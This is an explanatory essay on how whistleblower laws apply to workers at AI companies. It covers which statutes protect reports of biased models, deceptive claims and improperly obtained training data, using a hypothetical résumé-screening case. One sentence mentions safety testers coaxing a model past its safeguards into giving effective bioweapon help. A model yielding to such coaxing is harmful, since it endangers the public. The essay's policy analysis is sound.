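# Whistleblower protections as a way to disclose harmful AI systems and their training data

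## What whistleblower laws protect and what insiders at AI companies can see

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone able to act on it. The recipient may be a manager, a government body, a lawyer, an outside expert or a journalist. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting in certain circumstances. Some also protect workers from lawsuits or provide payment for useful information. In the AI industry, a report might concern a model that treats men and women differently, a dangerous ability found in testing, or training data (the text, images, records or labels a model learns from) that the company had no right to use.

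Official definitions of a whistleblower differ in scope. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) defines whistleblowers as employees who report misconduct or illegal activity by their employers. *Whistleblowing 101*, a guide from the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises members of the US House of Representatives on whistleblower laws, includes anyone who discloses evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not retaliation follows. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm done to a worker because of a report.

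Most whistleblowers, according to the same guide, see themselves as committed employees doing their jobs, and the order in which they report concerns fits that. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of the 30 first went to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside it. Famous cases probably overstate how often whistleblowers go outside, because complaints that managers resolve internally rarely attract public attention, though Beri and Baker note that other research has found the same shift from internal to external reporting.

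### Leaks, public warnings and audits

Leaking and whistleblowing can overlap. *The Whistleblower Project*, which the Society of Professional Journalists produced with the Government Accountability Project, a group that represents whistleblowers, describes a leaker as an anonymous source who gives out unauthorised information about the inner workings of an agency or company. It describes a whistleblower as a worker whose information shows serious wrongdoing or abuse of public trust. But Santa Clara University's *Whistle Blowing in the Public Sector* repeats the Government Accountability Project's list of four ways to blow the whistle, which includes leaking evidence of wrongdoing to the media.

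A disclosure can be both a leak and whistleblowing, because "leak" describes how information got out and "whistleblowing" describes what the information showed. An employee who anonymously sends a reporter the plans for an unreleased product has leaked. If she sends the reporter a failed safety test that her company concealed, she has also blown the whistle. The label matters for her reputation, but in court it matters less than what she disclosed and to whom. Some laws protect no disclosure to the press, however serious the matter.

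Insiders can also resign and warn the public. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to the loss of control over AI systems, and asked companies to stop silencing critics. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The letter gave the signatories' judgement of where the industry was heading but disclosed no particular test, dataset or incident, and a law that protects evidence of wrongdoing does little to protect such a judgement. The signatories themselves complained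 that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Unlike any of these people, auditors are brought in by arrangement with the company. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House task force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An outside auditor can be more independent than an employee and can compare companies, but depends on access that the company controls and usually signs a contract about what they may disclose. An auditor who takes an alarming finding to a regulator against the client's wishes is in much the same position as a whistleblower, and needs a law that covers contractors.

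### The engineer and the résumé model

Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer works for a firm that sells employers a model for screening résumés. The model passes some applications on to a recruiter and rejects the rest. She finds an internal test in which 30% of women and 42% of equally qualified men pass, which makes a woman about 71% as likely to pass as an equally qualified man.

She keeps reading and learns that the firm scraped its training résumés, using software to copy them in bulk from a site whose terms forbid it. The firm has told its customers that the data were licensed and that it tested the model for bias. The claim about licences looks plainly false. The claim about testing is harder to call false, because a test does exist, but the firm never told customers the result.

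She does not know whether anyone senior has read the test, or whether a lawyer looked at the scraping and thought it defensible. Her findings also differ in kind. The test result may amount to discrimination, the scraping breached a website's terms, and the sales claim may mislead. A law that protects her when she reports the sales claim may not protect her when she reports the scraping.

### Five questions for any whistleblower law

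Whether a law helps a worker depends on who she is, what she reports, whom she tells, what she believes when she tells them, and what remedy she can get if the firm punishes her anyway. A report that meets the law's conditions on the first four is called a protected disclosure. An antiretaliation law forbids retaliation for such a report and gives the worker a remedy.

The engineer is the easy case because she or he is an employee, and whistleblower laws typically cover current and former employees. Some also cover applicants, interns and volunteers, while others limit protection for staff on probation, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* by the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. With AI companies, the harder question is whether the laws should cover contractors. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call this question central in *The California Report on Frontier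 AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They note that wider coverage would burden companies, which may need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks.

Many whistleblower laws protect only reports that someone has broken the law. Others also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", which covers serious, concrete risks even where no law forbids them. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives an example in which safety testers learn that a model, after a little coaxing past its safeguards, gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company releases it anyway. Unless the release breaks some rule, a law that covers only violations doesn't protect a tester who tells the government. Such a law may suit the résumé engineer better, because discrimination in hiring can be illegal, while an unfair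 rejection doesn't fit easily under a clause about danger to public health or safety.

Federal whistleblower laws can differ widely in whom a worker may tell and still be protected, as two statutes in the Congressional Research Service's compilation show. A 1980 law on asbestos in schools protects an employee who brings the problem "to the attention of the public". The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 lists the recipients it covers, including the Treasury Secretary, the Attorney General, federal regulators, members of Congress and the worker's own supervisors, but not newspapers.

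The usual standard for a worker's state of mind is reasonable belief. The law protects a worker whose report proves mistaken if she sincerely believed it and had grounds to. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* recommends an objective version of this test and would make the worker's motive irrelevant. Under such a law, the engineer's dislike of her manager would not count against her. She would also keep her protection if the 0.71 later turned out to come from a coding error, as long as a sensible colleague with the same file could have believed it too.

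A worker who wins a retaliation claim may get the job back, lost pay and legal fees. The deadline for filing can be as short as 30 days, under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, or as long as three years, under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal civil servants. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act forbids retaliation but provides no way to seek relief for it.

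Much depends on who has to prove why a worker was fired. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the allegation. Outsiders can hardly tell who is right, and a worker who had to prove her employer's true motive would often lose for that reason alone. Some statutes require less of the worker. Under the 2009 federal stimulus law, she need only show that her report was a contributing factor in the reprisal, and she may use how soon the reprisal followed the report as evidence. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

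The United States has no single whistleblower law for private-sector workers, who rely instead on state laws, court-made doctrines, and federal statutes for particular industries and subjects, from railways to food safety. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the antiretaliation rules of more than twenty federal laws, according to its *Whistleblower Protection*. None of the federal statutes is specific to technology workers, so the engineer has to look for one that covers what she found.

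### A ban on retaliation, an immunity and a reward

People often speak of "whistleblower protection" as one thing, when lawmakers have at least three tools and each does a separate job.

A ban on retaliation restrains the employer. If the firm dismisses the engineer for a protected disclosure, she can sue or complain to an agency. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57% to 67% of their cases, a range that reflects gaps in the record. But most such bans cover only actions within the employment relationship. The House Ombuds' office warns that private employers can also retaliate with a civil suit, such as one for defamation, and that the cost of defending it can hurt even a worker who is in the right.

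An immunity is a rule that a given disclosure cannot lead to liability, and a worker raises it as a defence when someone sues or prosecutes her. US trade secret law contains one for certain disclosures made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. This matters a great deal in AI, where a company may claim that its test results and data sources are trade secrets, meaning roughly that they have value because others do not know them and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. An immunity does not, however, get anyone their job back. If the firm dismisses the engineer and then sues her for disclosing the bias test, she needs the ban on retaliation to challenge the dismissal and the immunity to defend against the lawsuit, and a statute that provides one may well lack the other.

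A reward gives someone still deciding whether to speak a financial reason to do so. The whistleblower programmes at the two main US financial market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, pay 10% to 30% of the sanction that results from a tip. Beri and Baker want something similar for AI. Their data suggest that money is rarely the only motive. It played a part in 27% of the cases, though rewards were seldom available, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to act partly for moral reasons. Such rewards also depend on an authority imposing a sanction, so they would not cover reports of most dangers that are still legal.

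### What insiders see, and which insiders

The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The table below shows roughly what that information includes. Job titles vary between companies, so the last column is a rough guide.

| Information | Where it sits | Who usually sees it |
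|---|---|---|
| Where training data came from | Scraping logs, licences, purchase contracts | Data engineers, buyers, lawyers |
| What the firm filtered out | Filter code, counts of deleted records | Data engineers, contractors who clean data |
| Internal bias tests | Pass rates by group, for each version of the model | Machine-learning engineers, evaluation staff |
| Safety evaluations | Results on dangerous abilities, failed safeguards | Safety researchers, outside testers under contract |
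| Incident logs | Complaints, failures after release, attempted fixes | Support and operations staff, content reviewers |
| Reasons for a launch | Meeting notes, risk sign-offs, objections that managers overruled | Executives, product managers, lawyers, safety leads |

Companies publish little of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers of large general-purpose models on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The low average is more reliable evidence than the drop, which is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, so secrecy on this scale is at least partly a choice. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data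 overlapped with the tests used to grade its model, an overlap that can make a model look better than it is.

Bommasani and colleagues explain that the origin of data matters because it bears on whether a collection contains images of child sexual abuse, whether an attacker could have tampered with it, and whether the owners agreed to its use. How a company filtered its data is even harder to reconstruct from outside. If the résumé firm had discarded every application with a gap in employment, it might have removed more women than men, and the finished model would contain no readable record of the deletion.

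Hardly anyone inside the company sees everything in the table either. The engineer could find the test and the scraping records because engineers work with such files. The sales staff know about the promise to customers, but they may have repeated it in good faith without ever hearing of a test. An executive who approved the launch might know of all three but have the least reason to report them.

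Data labellers, who mark up examples for a model to learn from, see details that others tend to miss. Many of them work for outside suppliers. They handle the examples one at a time and read the written instructions, which are among the things Wan and colleagues ask companies to disclose for their index. At a firm like the engineer's, a labeller might grade old résumés as strong or weak under instructions to mark down career breaks. She would never see the 30% and 42% figures, but she would know about the instructions, a likely cause of the difference. If she worked for a supplier and the law protected only a company's own employees, she could not safely tell anyone.

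## The argument that insiders can expose what outsiders cannot

Because insiders see much that outsiders don't, some legal scholars want the law to rely on them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, makes this case at length. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, saw little sign that US legislators would deal with biased algorithms, so she looked for remedies inside the companies. She proposed codes of conduct and statements in which companies assess the effects of their own systems. She also proposed whistleblowing, partly because companies might write the codes and statements to suit themselves.

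The argument for whistleblowing is that employees can look for bias in a system when outsiders cannot. People harmed by a biased system usually cannot see the bias, and trade secrecy stops outside investigators from looking for it. US law already lets employees show what they find, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. Companies that know this may behave better before anyone reports them.

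Katyal raises several objections herself. She was writing mainly about systems that score and sort people, like the résumé model. Some of her objections matter more for today's large general-purpose models, and others matter less.

### What outsiders can find out for themselves

In September 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a discrimination charge against Facebook, alleging that one of its tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The ACLU's lawyer said that people harmed were hard to find, because a woman who never sees an advertisement does not know she missed it. Applicants to the résumé firm's customers at least know they were rejected, but they cannot see the gap in pass rates, and a single rejection looks the same whether or not the model is biased.

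Outsiders can sometimes test a system without seeing inside it, for example by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex. Katyal describes four researchers who planned such tests on housing and job websites, using fake profiles and automated copying. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the sites' terms forbade these methods. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), a federal court found that the act did not cover most of what they planned, but did cover creating fake accounts.

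Some of Katyal's own examples came to light without a whistleblower. In Italy, a programmer allegedly conspired with officials to shorten the yellow phase of traffic lights so cameras would catch more drivers. The number of tickets made officials suspicious. In New Jersey, a court made a developer disclose a breathalyser's source code, and the review found that the device could seem to work while running invalid code.

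These cases weaken the claim that only insiders can expose a bad system, but much of it still holds. An outside test covers a small share of the inputs a system might receive, and it rarely shows what the company knew. A large customer of the résumé firm could work out pass rates from its own applicants, but could not learn that the firm had already run the same test and kept the result to itself.

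Anyone can question a public chatbot, so outsiders can test a released general-purpose model more easily than they could test many of the systems Katyal had in mind. Her argument is strongest for models still in development and the data behind them, because outsiders have no such access to either.

Katyal uses the voting-machine maker Diebold to show that trade secrecy is a real obstacle to outside scrutiny. When North Carolina required voting-machine companies to deposit their source code with an approved agent, Diebold fought the rule in court and then left the state. Katyal also points out that nobody can check whether code qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, so companies can claim secrecy for material that may not qualify. But full publication could destroy a legitimate secret or help people game the system. A confidential report to an official avoids most of that harm, which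 is much of why the approach appeals to her.

### What an employee can show

If the engineer gives a lawyer the model's source code, the lawyer will not find a line in it that rejects women. Katyal concedes that code reveals little by itself, because a system may discriminate only in combination with particular data. Investigators have to run the system on data to see what it does.

She also borrows the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between three reasons outsiders fail to understand an algorithm. The company may be concealing it, the material may be too technical for most readers, or machine learning may be too complex for anyone to follow. A whistleblower can end the concealment and explain the technical parts to an official, but can't help much with the complexity if the whistleblower's own team does not know why the model behaves as it does.

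Reading code is even less useful with a large modern model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. But this objection probably counts for less against whistleblowing than it did in 2019, because much of the revealing evidence is now in other documents. The engineer can show the pass rates, the date of the test and what the firm told its customers without having to explain why the model passes fewer women. A failed safety evaluation or a log of scraped websites is just as easy to understand.

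When the dispute is about how a model would behave in untested conditions, an official would need the model itself, along with the hardware and specialists to run it. An employee cannot lawfully supply any of these on her own.

### Lawful channels and unclear violations

The immunity that Katyal relies on comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). She likes it because it covers reports about any suspected violation of law, while many whistleblower statutes cover only one subject, and because the officials and lawyers who receive a secret have their own duties to protect it. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or the public. This excludes the disclosure in her opening example, in which Christopher Wylie told the press how the firm Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles.

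A harder problem is that employees often cannot tell whether what they have found is illegal. The engineer doesn't know whether a ratio of 0.71 amounts to unlawful discrimination, or whether the scraping gives anyone a claim against the firm. Katyal answers that the engineer can ask a lawyer in confidence before accusing anybody. That is a fair answer for the engineer, since laws on hiring discrimination already exist, but it is less help to a safety tester whose company can release a dangerous model without breaking any rule. Of Katyal's caveats, this one has probably grown most in importance, because as models become more general, more of their possible harms fall outside rules that legislators wrote for particular industries.

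Employees may also take more than they need. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a worker had kept a large number of confidential documents, and a federal judge in Virginia wrote that whistleblowing policy does not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of them. An employee at an AI company might take a drive holding millions of people's résumés, or a copy of a model that a thief could run without its safeguards, so a careless disclosure could do far more damage than in 2007.

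The engineer has little reason to take so much, because a short test report and a note of where the firm keeps its scraping logs would be enough to start an inquiry. A worker will be more tempted to take extra material if she suspects that the company will delete the evidence as soon as she speaks.

### Deterrence and its side effects

Katyal expects the mere possibility of a report to make companies more careful, even where the penalty is uncertain. *Corporate Whistleblowers and Financial Incentives* (Tutton and Brand, 2024), a review written for a debate over Australian law, says that regulatory theory supports her view. A company that fears an external report has a reason to run a proper internal channel, investigate the reports it receives and obey the law more generally.

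A company also has a reason to tell fewer people. Katyal quotes a lawyer's warning about the DTSA that "individuals cannot disclose if they have no access to the information". This matters more for today's leading AI developers, because they have good security reasons to limit who can handle their most advanced models, and those limits leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

How much insiders can help depends on what the company is hiding. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes as one of six ways for states to check that others are following rules on large-scale AI. They judge such programmes simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well they work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A company would struggle to hide the training of a large model from its whole workforce,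 but a decision to ignore one bad test result might involve only three people.

Fear of whistleblower reports could also discourage a company from creating evidence. If the managers of the résumé firm worry that someone will leak a bias test, their easiest precaution is never to run one. A whistleblower law cannot prevent that, but a duty to test can. Katyal's proposed impact statements would help by having companies study whether a system harms particular groups and whether a less discriminatory design exists.

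### How much wrongdoing employees bring to light

Katyal cites figures on fraud to show that employees are a good source of information. She writes that employee tips led to nearly 40% of initial detections, compared with 16.5% for internal audits and 13.4% for management reviews.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects such figures every two years by asking its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Only 55% of the tips came from employees, and many of the others came from customers and vendors. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds, or at most about 30% if every anonymous tip also came from an employee.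 Katyal's figure, which she took from a newspaper article, probably includes tips from outsiders as well as employees.

There is good reason to doubt that even the 24% figure carries over to AI, though it would be impressive if it did. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job to enrich oneself by misusing the employer's resources. The employer is the victim and usually wants to know. In the engineer's case, the employer benefits from the wrongdoing. A manager who would welcome her report of a colleague's false expenses may be much less receptive to a report that the company's main product discriminates.

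Frauds committed by companies themselves are a closer comparison. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 securities class actions (lawsuits brought by groups of investors) against large US corporations. Employees had brought forward only about 18% of the cases. The two studies count different things, so the gap between 24% and 18% means little. Both figures suggest that employees expose a substantial share of known frauds, but not most.

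Researchers can count only known wrongdoing, as Butler and colleagues point out. If only employees know about a fraud and all of them stay silent, it never enters the figures, so nobody can say what share of all misconduct insiders report, in finance or in AI. Technology companies account for only 91 of the cases in the 2026 survey, which was not designed to find biased models or improperly obtained training data.

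### What thirty known cases suggest

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases of individual whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, using lists kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. They spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. They left a field blank where the record was unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

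At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Most of the organisations had more than 10,000 staff. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering it. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit. That could easily happen at an AI company, where the person who finds a problem in the training data may have helped to collect it.

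At least 90% also understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The same may not be true at AI companies, where few employees know about more than part of the company's work.

Even among people who went ahead with whistleblowing, at least 43% feared retaliation and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Social pressure discouraged at least 47%. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57% but helped those of 17% to 30%, which is surprisingly high, perhaps partly because the cases were famous.

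Beri and Baker draw on this material and other research to make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive reports about AI. Some are better supported than others.

| Recommendation | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of the sanction | Money played a part in 27% of cases, though few could expect a reward; experiments and economic models |
| 2. Set sanctions high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law | Economic reasoning |
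| 3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban before anyone complains | Retaliation in 57% to 67% of cases |
| 4. Offer witness protection after threats of violence | Death threats in at least four of the 30 cases |
| 5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or online | Lower personal risk; only four people in the sample sought anonymity |
| 6. Protect identities with strong cybersecurity | Two of those four later lost their anonymity |
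| 7. Give the office enough staff and money | Complaints that the US securities regulator has too few people to sift its tips |
| 8. Publicise the office and require training about it | Slow starts at earlier programmes |
| 9. Build trust, for example through public endorsements | Doubts among whistleblowers that anyone would act |
| 10. Offer advice to people who are unsure | Signs of distress; violations that are hard to recognise |

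The tenth would help the engineer most at the start. An adviser could tell her whether she has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation before she risks her job.

The study's main weakness is that it includes only people who spoke up and were heard. To learn what makes someone report, a researcher would also want to know about colleagues who saw the same thing and kept quiet, and about reports that led nowhere. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and gathered what they could about silent colleagues, but the information was too thin to publish as separate data. Fame probably distorts the sample too, most clearly in how many whistleblowers were anonymous, because a story with a named hero gets more coverage.

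The sample is also small. Even if the thirty people on the lists were a fair sample of all whistleblowers, the true share with a moral motive could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The broad finding is still plausible, because Beri and Baker cite separate interviews with 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose lawsuits could have paid them a good deal of money. They named integrity, justice and altruism as their leading motives.

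### Duties, protection and money

Interviews held afterwards cannot show what would have changed a person's mind, so some researchers have turned to experiments. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees about a hypothetical company that cheated the government on a construction contract by overcharging and supplying too little, at some risk to the public. The employees predicted what they and other people would do under different legal rules. Some rules offered money or protection, and others imposed a duty to report or a penalty for silence.

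Feldman and Lobel found that offering a reward sometimes reduced reporting. According to Katyal's summary of their results, when people find the misconduct morally offensive, a duty to report may be enough, and payment may be unnecessary or even harmful. Money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor. If this holds for AI, a duty might be enough to get the résumé firm's hidden bias test reported, but an engineer who thought the scraping trivial might need a reward to report it.

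People may not know whether they would report their employer, and saying in a survey that they would carries no risk. Butler and colleagues therefore ran a laboratory experiment with real payoffs. Participants formed firms of three. A manager could break the rules in a way that benefited the whole firm but cost other participants, who played the public, money. An employee could then report the manager, which triggered an automatic fine. In some rounds the employee lost money by reporting, and in others she gained money. The researchers also varied whether members of the public could send her a smiling or frowning face, and whether they knew how much the misconduct had cost them.

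Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) reported in an earlier version of the paper that rewards clearly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken people's other motives. But another experiment, *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, found that in certain contexts a reward programme reduced reporting below the level with no programme. Its participants, who included auditors and accountants, read about a superior's fraud and estimated how likely a colleague was to report it. They thought a prompt report was less likely when a reward scheme existed but the fraud was too small to qualify than when there was no scheme. The prospect of money seems to have shifted the decision from whether reporting was right to whether the payment was worth the risk.

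These results can be reconciled. A reward people expect to receive probably encourages reporting, and one that is out of reach may do harm. The laboratory findings deserve more trust on how people respond to money, because participants had money at stake. Neither experiment reproduces years of friendship with colleagues a report would hurt, or the fear of never working in the field again.

Evidence on protection without payment is harder to find, but some comes from Australia, which strengthened its protections for corporate whistleblowers in 2019 without offering rewards. Its corporate regulator received 826 whistleblower disclosures in the four financial years before the reform and 3,028 in the four years after, according to Tutton and Brand. The proportion worth pursuing seems to have stayed fairly steady, at around one in eleven, so the number of useful reports probably rose too. A public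 inquiry into misconduct at banks published its report in 2019 and may explain part of the increase.

### How rewards work, and whether they suit AI

The United States rewards whistleblowers in two main ways. Under the False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the whistleblower supplies information and the regulator decides whether to bring a case. The whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the sanctions, but only if the information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million.

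Few whistleblowers receive an award. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Many awards relate to tips from earlier years, so these numbers do not give the odds of success, but whistleblowers who resign cannot count on a payment. A reward also does not compensate for harm. Tutton and Brand explain that someone may supply good evidence, suffer badly for it and get nothing, because the regulator drops the case, loses it or wins too small a penalty.

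The best non-experimental evidence for rewards comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of large US corporations. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in industries where they could win money under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in other industries. The rewards may not explain the whole gap, because industries that depend on government money differ from others in many ways, some of which may also make fraud easier for employees to spot or prove.

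Beri and Baker think the case for paying whistleblowers is especially strong in AI, because employees at leading developers may give up very high salaries and work in a small field where a reputation for disloyalty spreads quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk at OpenAI. To match that amount, an award of 10% would need a sanction of almost $20 million, and an award of 30% would need one of more than $6 million. Beri and Baker would therefore set awards above the 10% to 30% range unless the sanctions were very large. They would keep every award below the sanction, since otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, report it and share the profit.

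Rewards also attract false or useless tips. Beri and Baker reply that these do little damage as long as the office rarely acts on them. Screening them out would be hard, because the office would need staff who can judge technical claims about models and would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

A large reward might also lead employees to bypass their managers, who could often fix a problem sooner than a regulator. In Iwasaki's (2025) economic model, as external rewards rise from a low level, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then less likely, and finally stops. Even if the model is right, a 30% reward may not be too large for AI, because the turning point will depend on how much employees trust their managers.

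The most serious difficulty for AI is that a reward that depends on a sanction favours reports of harm that has already happened. A tester who persuades an agency to stop a dangerous launch may earn nothing because there is nothing to fine, while a colleague who waits for the damage could collect millions. Legislators could reduce the problem by penalising earlier failures, such as skipping a required test or lying about its result, so that a whistleblower could earn a reward before anyone was hurt.

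For the same reason, rewards fit some AI rules much better than others. Beri and Baker suggest that a programme could help expose the smuggling of AI chips into China, which breaks existing US export controls and involves shipments and payments that can be traced. They also advise legislators to consider starting small and adding more laws over time, partly because companies might use a very generous programme as an excuse to resist audits.

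## Reporting bias, misuse and data violations under general US law

Most AI workers who report a problem have to rely on laws written with other industries in mind. The federal laws each cover only particular subjects, but some states protect reports of almost any violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI considers one of these state laws, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI developers, most of which are headquartered in California.

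### Bias in hiring and bias elsewhere

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its opposition clause also forbids them to punish workers for opposing a practice that Title VII makes unlawful. Complaining to a manager counts as opposition. A worker who is mistaken about the law is still protected if her belief is reasonable. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a claim because no reasonable person could have believed that the single incident the worker had complained about violated Title VII.

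The clause covers only employment. It can protect the engineer who reports that a résumé model passes fewer women, because that complaint is about hiring. Title VII does not protect a colleague who reports that a chatbot gives women worse medical advice, however strong her evidence. Lending is one of the few consumer fields with its own whistleblower protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 protects workers at lenders and their service providers who report violations of consumer finance law, including credit discrimination.

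Courts also disagree about whether an employee who reports discrimination as part of her ordinary duties has "opposed" it. A company's own bias testers are the most likely to find a problem, so they have the most to lose if courts hold that such reports don't count as opposition.

The engineer has no evidence that anyone meant to exclude women. Her figures suggest disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without a good business reason. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest rate of any group. In her test, women passed at about 71% of the rate for men.

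Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. In July 2026 the labour-law blog OnLabor noted that the Labor Department had removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, a separate law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes.

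This retreat should not make the engineer's belief unreasonable. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, and rejected applicants can still sue. Whether her belief is reasonable depends on the law that courts apply, which an agency's choice of cases does not change. But the EEOC is now unlikely to investigate the bias itself, and her employer may cite the new policy to argue that nobody could have thought the practice unlawful.

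That argument is weaker where state law forbids the same thing. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, an employer can break the state's discrimination law by using an automated system that screens out women, even unintentionally. A further executive order in December 2025 aims to block states from regulating AI, according to whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). It does not repeal those regulations either.

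The engineer's claim probably doesn't fail just because her firm's customers, rather than the firm itself, use the model to hire people. In *Flowers v. Columbia College Chicago* (2005), a federal appeals court applied Title VII's ban on retaliation to a worker who had complained about a different employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling screening software had acted as the employers' agent and was itself liable under Title VII.

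Title VII therefore probably protects her report of the bias test, as long as she calls the problem discrimination in hiring. If she tells her manager only that the model is "poorly calibrated for women", the firm could later say it thought she was commenting on accuracy.

### False statements to investors, governments and customers

Misuse and deception are harder to match to a federal law, because the protection depends largely on whom the company misled.

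Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron hid a huge fraud against its shareholders. Section 806 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. The Supreme Court extended this protection in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) to employees of private contractors that work for listed companies. A worker files a complaint with the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days.

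Suppose executives at a listed AI company tell investors that a model passed an evaluation, and a safety tester there learns that it failed. Section 806 would probably protect her if she reported this. If the executives had never mentioned the evaluation, she would have a much weaker case, because she would be reporting a danger without an obvious fraud.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also protects workers who report violations of securities law at unlisted companies, but only if they report to the SEC. AI start-ups raise large sums from private investors, and lying to those investors can be securities fraud. In June 2024 the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a private start-up that sold AI recruiting tools, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million by lying about the company's customers and revenue, among other things. A worker who wins a Dodd-Frank claim can receive twice their lost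 pay.

The False Claims Act applies when a company obtains federal money through false statements. It lets whistleblowers share in what the government recovers and forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop the fraud. If the résumé firm sold its model to a federal agency after falsely promising that it had licensed the training data, the engineer could use this law. The lie would have to be material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision to pay. A promise about licences that the agency had written into the contract would be good evidence of that, stronger than a claim in a brochure.

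Most of the firm's customers are private employers, so the law most relevant to its sales claims may be the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of falsely advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias. The company had also advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of only about 100,000 people. These allegations closely resemble what the engineer has found.

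The FTC Act does not ban retaliation against employees. Encode AI's *Whistleblower Protections*, an advocacy group's guide for AI workers, lists five federal programmes for whistleblowers, none of them run by the FTC. A 2021 House bill would have added protection against retaliation, but Congress did not pass it. An employee who reports deception to the FTC may therefore have no federal claim if her employer fires her for it.

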